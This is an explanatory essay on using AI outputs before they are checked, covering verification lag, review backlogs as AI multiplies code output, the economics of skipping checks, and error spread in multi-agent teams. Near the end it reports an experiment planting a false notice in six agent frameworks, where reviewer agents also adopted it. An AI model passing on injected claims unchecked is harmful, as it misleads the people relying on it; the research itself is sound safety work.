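# Acting on AI outputs before they have been verified

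## What it means to act before an output is verified

AI systems write answers, code, records and recommendations, and some also act directly, for instance by sending a payment or changing a file. Checking such work usually takes longer than producing it. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes this imbalance in scientific research. A language model can produce a literature review or a derivation within moments, but a researcher may have to read the original sources, reproduce a result or run an experiment to find out whether it is sound. Even a short reply can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate. People who cannot or will not wait use the output before checking it, and some never check it.

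The problem is older than today's chatbots. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists predictions that can't be checked right away: a bank confirms fraud only after a dispute, a laboratory result settles a diagnosis, and a borrower defaults months after the lender approved the loan.

### An example and the terms it needs

Take a firm that receives 1,000 invoices a day. An AI system reads the supplier's bank details from each invoice and misreads 1% of them. The firm pays at once, and two days later a clerk compares the details with those that the suppliers themselves have supplied. (The figures are invented, and round on purpose.)

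An *output* is anything an AI system produces that a person or another program can use, such as the bank details here. *Verification*, or a check, tests the output against evidence that does not come from the process that produced it. The clerk's comparison meets this definition, but asking the same system whether it is sure does not. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets a related condition for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. The verdict must come from a component other than the producer, and a controller must enforce it so that the producing model cannot choose to ignore it. This condition is looser than the definition above in one respect, because it allows a second call to the same model if that call sees only restricted input. The second call may miss the same errors as the first, and Afoud and Wu prefer to use a separate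 model.

The *verification lag* is the time between the first use of an output and the result of its check. For the invoices, it is two days. Machine-learning researchers use a related term, verification latency. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) defines it as T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is the time at which an item arrives and T(y) the time at which its true label arrives. The two measures differ when an output is not used as soon as it arrives. If an invoice arrives on Monday, the firm pays it on Wednesday and the clerk reports the result of the check on Friday, the latency is four days, while the lag is only the two days during which the firm has made a payment that might be wrong.

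Counting from first use fits Celik and Al-Hashimi's argument that, in research, liability begins when someone carries an unchecked contribution into a later claim or decision, and that delay alone creates none. They point to OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, some of which OpenAI later revised or withdrew. A manuscript that nobody builds on can wait for review without doing much damage, but once another mathematician uses its theorem in a new proof, the delay does harm if the theorem is false.

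That mathematician is practicing *early reliance*, which means using an output before its check has returned a result. The new proof is a *downstream decision*, a later decision or computation that takes the output as an input. Early reliance differs from overreliance, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as a person accepting an incorrect AI output. The invoice firm relies early 1,000 times a day, and about ten of those cases are also overreliance, but the firm can't tell which ten when it pays.

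### Four orders of use and checking

Use and checking can follow one another in four ways, and the same firm could adopt any of them.

| Order | With the invoices | Verification lag |
|---|---|---|
| Check then use | The clerk confirms the details, then the firm pays | None |
| Use while checking | The firm pays while the clerk is already working through the same invoices, and stops or recalls a payment when she finds a misreading | Minutes or hours |
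| Use then check | The firm pays at once and the clerk checks two days later | Two days |
| Use without checking | The firm pays and nobody compares the details | No end |

European banks now offer a version of the first order for this kind of payment. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name and the account belong together, and the answer is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". The service covers standard euro transfers as well as instant ones, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *How can I send a payment from my bank instantly*. It would catch many misread account numbers before any money moved. But Meußer, Huertas and Siebrecht point out in *Verification of Payee requirements (VoP) under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)*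 that payers who are not consumers may waive it, so a company can still send its payments unchecked. The firm in the example has either waived the service or pays through a system that lacks it.

People also check AI outputs before acting on them where no rule or institution requires it. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. A partner at a Kenyan law firm told them that the firm's librarian checks legislation against the official Gazette and with the government printers, to see whether Parliament has changed it. The partner's team may start from an AI draft but must then go back to the statutes and parliamentary reports. This is verification in the full sense, because the Gazette is independent of the chatbot. A financial consultant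 used a weaker check, giving three AI tools the same prompt and comparing the replies, which helps only to the extent that the tools make different mistakes. A trainer in the power sector warned that people who use AI outside their own field cannot review what it gives them. The interviews show how such habits work but not how common they are, because the researchers recruited only regular users and relied mostly on the workers' own accounts.

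A further reason to check a software agent's actions before they run is that later checks can miss a silent failure altogether. For example, a test passes if it does not cover the part of the file that the agent corrupted. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a verifier that inspects each action before the agent carries it out and admits or refuses it.

Yet experienced users of such agents tend to move away from approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's analysis of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of steps that users interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving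 every step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. In the terms used here, users move from "check then use" towards "use while checking". Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but the figures measure checking only loosely. Some users interrupt because the agent is slow or because they want to take the next step themselves, and a user who approves a step may have barely looked at it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a proposed code change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified.

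One person may use an output while someone else, whom they may not know of, is still checking it. In May 2023 a fabricated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media while officials and journalists were still establishing that nothing had happened. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that a brief market movement coincided with the episode before the denials took hold. Traders had the opportunity to act on the image, but the timing does not prove that they did.

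In software development, people normally use code before checking it, and the lag can be very long. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites measurements by Cabral, Minku and colleagues, who found that developers discovered defects anywhere from one day to over 11 years after the change that caused them, with medians typically near or below 90 days. Researchers who train programs to predict defects therefore set a waiting time, often 90 days, and treat the absence of a reported defect by then as a check that the change is clean. With a 90-day wait, a change whose defect surfaces in the second year will have been labeled clean for most of the time since it was made.

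In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This includes 24% who had done so only rarely and 42% who had done so sometimes or more often. The full survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). It measured how many people skip the check rather than how many outputs go unchecked, and someone who skips it for the wording of a birthday message counts the same as someone who skips it for a contract.

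### How early reliance differs from ordinary uncertainty

Acting on something unconfirmed counts as early reliance only if a check exists or is planned, and its result could still change what is done. Without these conditions, the term would cover nearly every decision. A farmer who sows in April without knowing the summer's weather is not relying early, because nobody can check the weather in advance.

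In the United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala writes that a farm sensor less accurate than a laboratory can still transform farming where the alternative is no measurement at all, provided that its users treat the reading as an estimate. A farmer with no laboratory in reach faces ordinary uncertainty and does the best she can with the sensor. But suppose she has also posted a soil sample to a laboratory, expects the result in ten days, and spreads fertiliser today based on the sensor reading. This is early reliance, because she could have waited for the laboratory's result before the first application, and that result could lead her to change the second.

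The distinction matters because waiting gives the user new information only if a check is coming. In that case, the user can act now or act later with better knowledge, and the choice depends on the consequences of a delay and of an error.

Some cases are borderline. A loan default shows that the lender's prediction was wrong, but by then the borrower has the money, so the default counts as a check only to the extent that the lender can still act on it, such as by refusing further credit. When a lender rejects an applicant, nobody learns whether she would have repaid. Machine-learning researchers use the term extreme latency for cases where the label, or true outcome, never arrives. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes it from null latency, where the label arrives instantly, and intermediate latency, where it arrives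 after a finite delay. A user who can never get the label faces ordinary uncertainty, unlike an employee who could have looked up a figure but didn't.

### How many wrong outputs are in use

Back to the invoices. Each payment stays unchecked for two days, so at any moment the unchecked payments are simply those of the last two days: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000. If 1% of them rest on misread details, about 20 are wrong. Nothing in the reasoning depends on invoices, and the general relation is

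wrong outputs in use = rate of use × verification lag × error rate

or W = r × L × e. The first part, r × L, is a case of Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory by which the average number of items in a stable system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they spend there.

Higher volume can cancel the benefit of a lower error rate. Suppose the firm buys a better system that misreads only 0.1% of invoices and, because it is so accurate, puts ten times as many invoices through it. With the same lag, W is still 10,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 20. The lag would probably grow too, since one clerk who cannot keep up with the new volume falls further behind every day.

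W is the number of mistakes that are uncorrected at any one time, which is different from the number made each day. Ten wrong payments leave the firm every day whether the clerk checks them two days later or one hour later. Checking sooner shortens the time each mistake goes uncorrected, so fewer are uncorrected at once, but only checking before payment stops the wrong payments from going out.

The relation also rests on assumptions that real offices will often break. It assumes that the clerk catches every error and that the firm corrects it immediately. L has to be the average lag, which can be far above the median when a few checks take years, as with the software defects. The relation also assumes that wrong outputs wait no longer than right ones. If the misread invoices are mostly the blurred ones, and the clerk leaves blurred invoices until last, the ten daily errors might wait six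 days each. Then 10 × 6 = 60 wrong payments are outstanding, although the average lag over all invoices could still be two days. If the lag of the wrong outputs has been measured, it is safer to use that.

Twenty is also an average. If the misreadings are independent, the number outstanding will be between about 11 and 29 roughly 95% of the time. But they may well not be independent. If a large supplier redesigns its invoice, for example, the system could read the wrong line on every copy and make forty errors in a morning.

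### What the count leaves open

Marwala asks how quickly people can detect an AI system's error and how much damage can occur before they intervene. W helps answer the first question but is of little help with the second, because it weights every wrong output equally. One misread digit may produce an account number that does not exist, in which case the bank returns the money and the firm loses a few days, while another may send a large sum to a stranger.

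The count also doesn't measure how much the firm can undo. If the stranger's account still holds the money and the stranger cooperates, the clerk's discovery on the second day is nearly as useful as one made before payment. If the money is gone by then, the clerk can do little more than record the loss.

Later decisions that use the record can repeat the mistake. The accounting program may save the misread account number in the supplier's file on the day of the first payment, creating a copy that is not among the 20. If the clerk pays a second invoice from the saved details the next morning, that payment repeats the mistake without any new misreading. Whoever recovers the first payment has to know that the copy exists, or the error will carry on into payments that nobody thinks to check.

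## Why checking falls behind production

The invoice firm's lag stays at two days only if its clerk can keep pace with the payments. AI makes keeping pace harder because a firm can multiply its output by running more copies of a program, while each additional check usually takes a person's time. Once the firm produces outputs faster than people can check them, the lag keeps growing.

### How a backlog builds up

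Suppose the firm still pays 1,000 invoices a day but the clerk can check only 800. Each day adds 200 unchecked payments to the pile. After 30 days, 6,000 are waiting, which is 7.5 days of work for her. If she takes them in order, a payment made on the thirtieth day waits about seven and a half days for its check, and one made on the sixtieth day waits fifteen. At an error rate of 1%, about 60 of the 6,000 payments are wrong. (This figure is simply the backlog times the error rate. The relation W = r × L × e does not apply while the backlog is growing.)

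Once a backlog exists, raising checking capacity to match volume only stops it from growing. If a colleague joins on day 31 and together they check 1,000 invoices a day, the backlog stays at 6,000 and every new payment waits six days. At 1,200 checks a day, they need 30 days to clear it.

The clerk could also start with the newest payments. Most would then be checked the same day, but 200 a day would never be checked. A manager who looked only at completed checks would see a short lag and miss the growing backlog. Alternatively, the clerk could work faster, cutting the average time per check from 36 seconds to 29 to complete 1,000 checks in an eight-hour day instead of 800. She would then keep up with the daily volume, but might lose some of the care that made the checks worth doing.

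Delays become long even before production exceeds capacity. In the simplest model of queueing theory, the average time from the arrival of an item to the end of its check is

1 / (capacity − arrivals)

with both rates measured per day. For a programmer who can review ten code changes a day, this gives:

| Changes arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average time until the review is complete |
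|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days |

Going from five changes a day to eight adds less than a third of a day of delay, while going from 9 to 9.9 adds nine days. This is because a reviewer can't save unused time. If only four changes arrive on Monday, she can't use Monday's spare hours to review the 14 that arrive on Tuesday. When arrivals average nine a day, she has room for only one extra review a day to work off the backlog.

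The formula assumes that there is a single reviewer, that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that no change leaves the queue without a review. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took equally long, the wait before a review starts would be half as long. Several reviewers sharing one queue would also shorten the wait, while an AI agent that submits twenty changes overnight would lengthen it. At 99% of capacity, a queue takes years to settle at its average, so the ten days in the table are not a forecast for next month. But delays still rise steeply near full capacity in all these cases, so a manager who keeps reviewers busy every hour of the day is also accepting long delays.

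More staff can shorten a queue of outputs waiting to be checked, but they can't make an outcome appear sooner. A lender that hires more analysts still has to wait to learn whether a borrower will default, and a software team that allows 90 days for defects to surface waits 90 days whatever its size. If the lender uses AI to approve ten times as many loans, it has ten times as many loans with unknown outcomes at any given time.

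### A company that tripled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and whose reviewers faced this kind of overload. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineering productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

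To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% at the start and kept rising as developers used the tools more. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use in April 2026. The raw average rose more, from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer per month, but it includes company-wide trends that may have other causes. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so the exact effect is uncertain. The cause of the extra volume made little difference to the people who had to review the code.

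Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company responded mostly by moving review to AI tools:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
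| automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages are shares of a total that grew to 3.1 times its original size. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%, but their number rose by roughly two thirds, so reviewers did more work than before. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, as their share grew from 11% to 32%.

Written comments are only a rough sign of how carefully someone reviewed a change. A reviewer may read closely and find nothing to criticize, and an automated tool that catches trivial mistakes leaves less to comment on. But the median reviewer continued to do about three reviews with comments a month while approving about twice as many changes without comment, as one would expect if reviewers had no more time to give.

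The waiting times also suggest that pull requests were queuing for human review. Before the increase, nine in ten pull requests with a commented human review took less than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the company used AI review and automatic approval to let more changes bypass human reviewers. A manager who watched only the overall figure could have believed that the reviewers had caught up.

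There was little sign that more bad code got through. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change declined slightly. Developers followed their AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than they did their other changes, but they also followed them with new features more often, by almost the same margin. This suggests that they were busier in general rather than repairing mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures cover only a short period and miss many defects and incidents, as well as code that is hard to maintain.

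This warning matters because AI-written changes increased most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026, so many of these changes had less than six months in which to fail. The median defect typically surfaces within about 90 days, but some take years. A large rise in ordinary defects would probably have begun to show at this company, but a rise in defects that take years to surface could not have. The flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but very weak evidence about the code's condition in 2028.

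### Better accuracy and more errors

Higher volume canceled the benefit of a more accurate system at the invoice firm, and it can also outweigh that benefit. At the April 2026 level of AI use in the company they studied, He and colleagues estimate that each developer's pull requests had risen by 80% and reverts by 40%, even though reverts per pull request had fallen by about a fifth.

The number of harmful changes that reviewers approve can also rise even when AI makes fewer errors per change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month, 2.5% of them are harmful, and reviewers miss 40% of the harmful ones. Reviewers then approve 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.4 = 10 harmful changes a month. If AI triples the volume and halves the share that is harmful, and reviewers still miss 40%, they approve 3,000 × 0.0125 × 0.4 = 15. To keep the number at 10, the harmful share would have to fall to a third of its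 old level.

This assumes that reviewers work as well under three times the load. If they rush and miss 60% of the harmful changes instead of 40%, they approve 22.5 of them a month, 2.25 times as many as at the start.

The company may still think this is worthwhile, since it gets three times as many changes with 1.5 or 2.25 times the harm. Its customers may disagree, because they run into more faulty changes than before and did not necessarily want all the new features.

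### Why a firm may skip the check

A firm in this position could produce less or pay for more checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why it may do neither. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can work with broad autonomy across many tasks.) They compare the cost of having an AI system perform a task, which they call the cost to automate, with the cost for people to establish that the system did it properly, the cost to verify. The cost to automate falls with more computing power and accumulated knowledge, while the cost to verify depends on human time and experience, and on how long feedback takes to arrive.

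If the cost to automate falls much faster than the cost to verify, AI systems can perform more and more tasks that people cannot afford to check. The key measure is then the verifiable share, the part of deployed AI work that people can afford to verify. For the invoice firm, a rough equivalent is the share of payments the clerk checks. It is 80% when she checks 800 of 1,000 payments, and it falls to 8% if payments rise to 10,000 and she still checks 800.

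Catalini and colleagues sort tasks by the cost of automating them and the cost of checking the results. Firms can safely use AI at scale for tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check. The dangerous tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and the paper calls this region the "Runaway Risk Zone". Tasks that are hard to automate stay with people, whether or not anyone can check them. On this account, chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code spread first because users could judge the results within seconds, which they can't do for longer tasks with higher stakes.

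The pressure to skip checks can grow even if checking gets no more expensive. Suppose an output costs €10 to produce and €2 to check. A firm that skips the check can undercut a careful competitor by about 17%. If AI reduces the production cost to €0.10 and the check still costs €2, the firm can undercut the competitor by about 95%.

Errors can cancel this saving only if the firm bears enough of the damage. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, each error causes €500 of damage, and the €2 check catches every error in time. The check then prevents €5 of expected damage per output, so a firm that bore the whole loss would pay for it. But if the firm bears only €150 of each €500, because customers or suppliers bear the rest, its expected loss is €1.50 per output and skipping the check is cheaper. Catalini and colleagues call this kind of problem a "Trojan Horse" externality, in which firms keep the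 gains from unverified work while others carry much of the risk. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini compares the hidden risk to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that somebody has to fix later.

### Whether checking capacity can grow

The theory assumes that the human capacity to check barely grows, and the software company's records partly support this. The number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two thirds, close to the 1.5-fold increase in reviewers, and the median reviewer wrote no more such reviews than before. The company gained capacity mainly by involving more people, and AI tools did not visibly help each person comment on more code.

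Catalini and colleagues go further and expect the supply of experienced checkers to shrink, because AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge. Murray reports that their paper cites research that found employment fell by around 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the prediction but does not confirm it, since people may gain expertise in other ways, and a shortage of senior reviewers would take years to appear.

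Checking is least likely to fall behind production where a machine can do it. A bank can compare a payee's name with an account number without having a clerk review each payment. Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalization and verification took another 17 hours.

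People still had to find out what the computer had checked. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, but a reader who took it as confirmation of the paper's argument would have been mistaken. Machines can greatly increase the capacity to check account numbers or the steps of a formal proof. The assumption that this capacity grows slowly is much more plausible for legal opinions and business plans, which are checked largely by human judgment.

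### Work that waits

If checks cannot keep up, finished work may wait. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a pattern that fits this outcome among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' activity changed. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

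| Stage | Activity relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks in later stages, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. A value below 1 means neither can easily replace the other, so even unlimited code would raise final output by only a finite amount if human effort stayed the same.

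They infer the bottleneck from the pattern, but a review backlog can explain only part of it. The sharpest drop, from 17.3 to 2.8, occurs between writing code and committing it, before colleagues normally review anything. This may be because AI tools write longer code for the same function, or because developers throw much of it away. The later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, does include review, but it may also reflect larger releases, since a release with twice as many changes still counts as one. Users may be a bottleneck too, since the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately while total use did not.

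Where the code really is waiting for a check, the delay protects users from its errors but also keeps them from its benefits. The pressure to release the code grows as the wait gets longer. At the company He and colleagues studied, completion times lengthened through 2025, and the company then let a growing share of changes pass without human review.

### Work that goes out unchecked

OpenAI published the mathematical manuscripts that Celik and Al-Hashimi use as an example before checks on them were complete. The release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results followed a fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computing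 as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

People take far longer to check the results than the AI took to produce them. If each family took a specialist two weeks, which is a guess, checking all 372 would take one specialist more than 14 years. Mathematicians cannot divide this work freely, because few can judge results outside their own field. Poor writing slows them further. A mathematician recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favorite problems unintelligible. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, considered seven relevant, and found one with a formal check in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

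About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, by the repository's own count. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported this figure at the end of November, though the count may be older. An OpenAI representative said about 50% of the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research. The two figures can both be right, since OpenAI may have verified some results without Lean.

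OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release stressed that its participation did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

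OpenAI could have released less at once. Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that when OpenAI presented ten results in the summer, the accompanying repository included Lean formalizations. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have started by announcing only the manuscripts that had Lean verification. This would have kept the other manuscripts out of circulation until somebody had checked them, but it would also have delayed results that may well be correct.

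Later that month, OpenAI tried a form of waiting with its work on another problem. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before they released it. They published it after about a month of controversy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a blog post, argues that the secrecy prevented experts from challenging misleading claims. This criticism is reasonable however good the proof is, because OpenAI had publicized the conclusion while the committee held back the evidence, so people could repeat the claim but not test it.

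By contrast, anyone could look for mistakes in the 722 manuscripts. The first withdrawals came within a day, on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others. Fakti reports that OpenAI discovered the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction that the other two relied on.

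## How an unverified error spreads into later decisions

The sign error that lost OpenAI three manuscripts caused a small *error cascade*, in which one error spreads through successive decisions. Database designers have long dealt with the same problem, and their version is the easiest to state exactly.

A database groups operations into transactions, and a transaction's changes become final only when it *commits*. Suppose transaction A credits €500 to a customer's account. Before A commits, transaction B reads the new balance and approves a withdrawal of €400. Reading uncommitted data like this is called a dirty read. If A then fails, the database restores the old balance and must cancel B as well, because B used a balance that included the failed credit. If transaction C has used a figure that B wrote, the database must cancel C too, and this chain of cancellations is called a cascading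 abort.

Rolling back B and C works only while they are uncommitted. Once the customer has left with the €400, the database cannot recover it. A common safeguard is therefore to let a transaction commit only after those whose data it has read. A stricter rule stops B from reading A's data until A commits. A's failure then affects no other transaction, but B has to wait. Where speed matters more, administrators can often choose a looser setting and accept some dirty reads.

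Relying on an output before it is checked resembles a dirty read, in which a database transaction uses data that another transaction has not yet committed. At the invoice firm, the misread account number in the supplier's file is like uncommitted data until the clerk checks it, and a second payment from that file relies on it. But a database can trace which transactions depend on which, and this can be used to identify which ones to cancel. The firm's accounting program may keep no list of the payments that used the saved number. A record of where an output came from and what was later built on it is called the output's *provenance*. Without it, the clerk who finds the misreading must work out for herself where the number was used.

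### Errors along a chain of steps

AI agents often carry out a long task as a chain in which each step uses the result of the one before. If every step has the error rate e and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Steps | Error rate of 1% per step | Error rate of 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
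| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake in a 50-step task. By the 69th step, the chance is about 50%.

Real chains differ from this calculation, partly because errors come in clusters. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, 100 chains of 50 steps each will contain about 50 errors, spread across about 40 chains. If instead one oddly formatted invoice makes every step in one chain go wrong, and the other 99 chains have no errors, the error rate is still 1% but only one chain is affected. For a given error rate per step, clustering makes a particular chain less likely to contain an error, but the chains that do contain errors have more of them.

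Later steps also sometimes correct earlier ones. Suppose that once a chain has gone wrong, each further step has a 10% chance of putting it right. The probability p that the chain is currently wrong then changes from step to step according to

p(next) = 0.9 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

Even a modest ability to correct errors makes it level off at about 9%, far below the 39.5% chance that a mistake has occurred in the first 50 steps.

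A later step can correct an error only if it has a way to recognize the error. An agent that reads that Paris is in Italy can catch the mistake using what it learned in training, but an agent that turns a misread account number into a payment order has nothing to check the number against.

### A model of spread between agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents divide up a task and read one another's messages, so an error can spread by many routes. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model this spread in *From Spark to Fire*, using equations like those for the spread of an infection.

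They follow one false claim. An agent has adopted it if its output states the claim or depends on it, so an agent that mentions the claim only to reject it does not count. The model uses three quantities:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim in round t.
- β, the adoption probability, is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from reading one other agent that holds it.
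- δ, the recovery rate, is the share of adoption that disappears in each round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

The update equation is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

where the product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and now adopts it from at least one other agent. With β = 0.3, an agent that reads one holder of the claim adopts it with a probability of 30%. If it reads three holders, the probability is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

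In the equation, those three messages count as three separate chances, even if all three agents copied the claim from the same place. A careful reader would count them as one piece of evidence. The equation is based on the assumption that language models don't do this, which can be tested empirically.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation simplifies, and the claim's spread is multiplied in each round by roughly

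1 − δ + β × ρ

The error's reach grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. Roughly, ρ measures how fast the number of routes through the network multiplies as routes get longer. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, and 2 for a coordinator that exchanges messages with four workers.

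Because of this growth factor, the verification lag matters more once outputs feed into other outputs. Suppose βρ is 0.6 and δ is 0.1 in a large network that completes one round a day. The error then grows by a factor of 1.5 daily, so it has spread about 2.25-fold if a check finds it after two days and about 17-fold if a check finds it after seven. At the invoice firm, the number of wrong payments outstanding rose only in proportion to the lag, because that count excluded payments that reuse an earlier misreading. In a network, the damage can grow much faster than the lag, at least until most agents have adopted the error.

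### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. Because no message comes back, the chain's spectral radius ρ is zero, and βρ can never exceed δ. By the growth condition, an error in a chain should never take off, however readily the agents adopt it.

An error can still reach the end of a chain of agents. For a chain of five, Xie and colleagues estimate a transmission probability of β = 0.92 per round and a recovery rate of δ = 0.005. Ignoring recovery, an error that starts with the first agent has a 0.92⁴, or about 72%, chance of reaching the fifth by the fourth round, and it can also arrive in a later round. In their experiment with this chain, an average of 92% of the agents were affected at the end.

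The contradiction arises because the spectral radius describes long-run growth. A chain has no loop to return the claim to an agent that has dropped it, so the claim would eventually die out. But with δ = 0.005, an agent would hold the claim for 200 rounds on average, and the chain delivers its final output after only a few. The condition may be a useful warning for networks with feedback, but it does not show that a chain is safe. Xie and colleagues call the risk index derived from it a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

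The close match between their fitted curves and these experiments is weak support for the model. The agents were passing on a random codeword rather than a false claim, so they had nothing to recognize as wrong, and a recovery rate near zero would be expected. For each network, the researchers ran 20 trials and fitted two parameters to four points on an average curve, which leaves little room for a poor fit. They also started the model with the codeword spread evenly across all agents, although in the experiment it began with one, so the fit gives little evidence of the route the codeword took. When they fitted the model to logs of attacks with false claims, the typical error was much larger, at about 17 percentage points.

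### Six teams and one planted error

Xie and colleagues ran a more direct test using six frameworks, which are software packages for assembling teams of agents. They set up teams of three or four agents in each framework, planted one error, and recorded which agents adopted it. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved.

| Framework | Who reads whom | Agents that had adopted the error at the end |
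|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Coordinator and workers | 100% |
| CrewAI | Coordinator and workers | 100% |
| AutoGen | Everyone reads everyone | 100% |
| CAMEL | Everyone reads everyone | 100% |

The teams included reviewer agents, and these adopted the error too. MetaGPT's setup suggests why. Its reviewer reads the requirements, design and code that earlier agents wrote. If the error is already in the requirements, the design and code will agree with it, so a reviewer that looks for inconsistencies finds none. To catch the error, the reviewer would need evidence from outside the team, such as the data source itself, and its review would then be verification in the sense used here.

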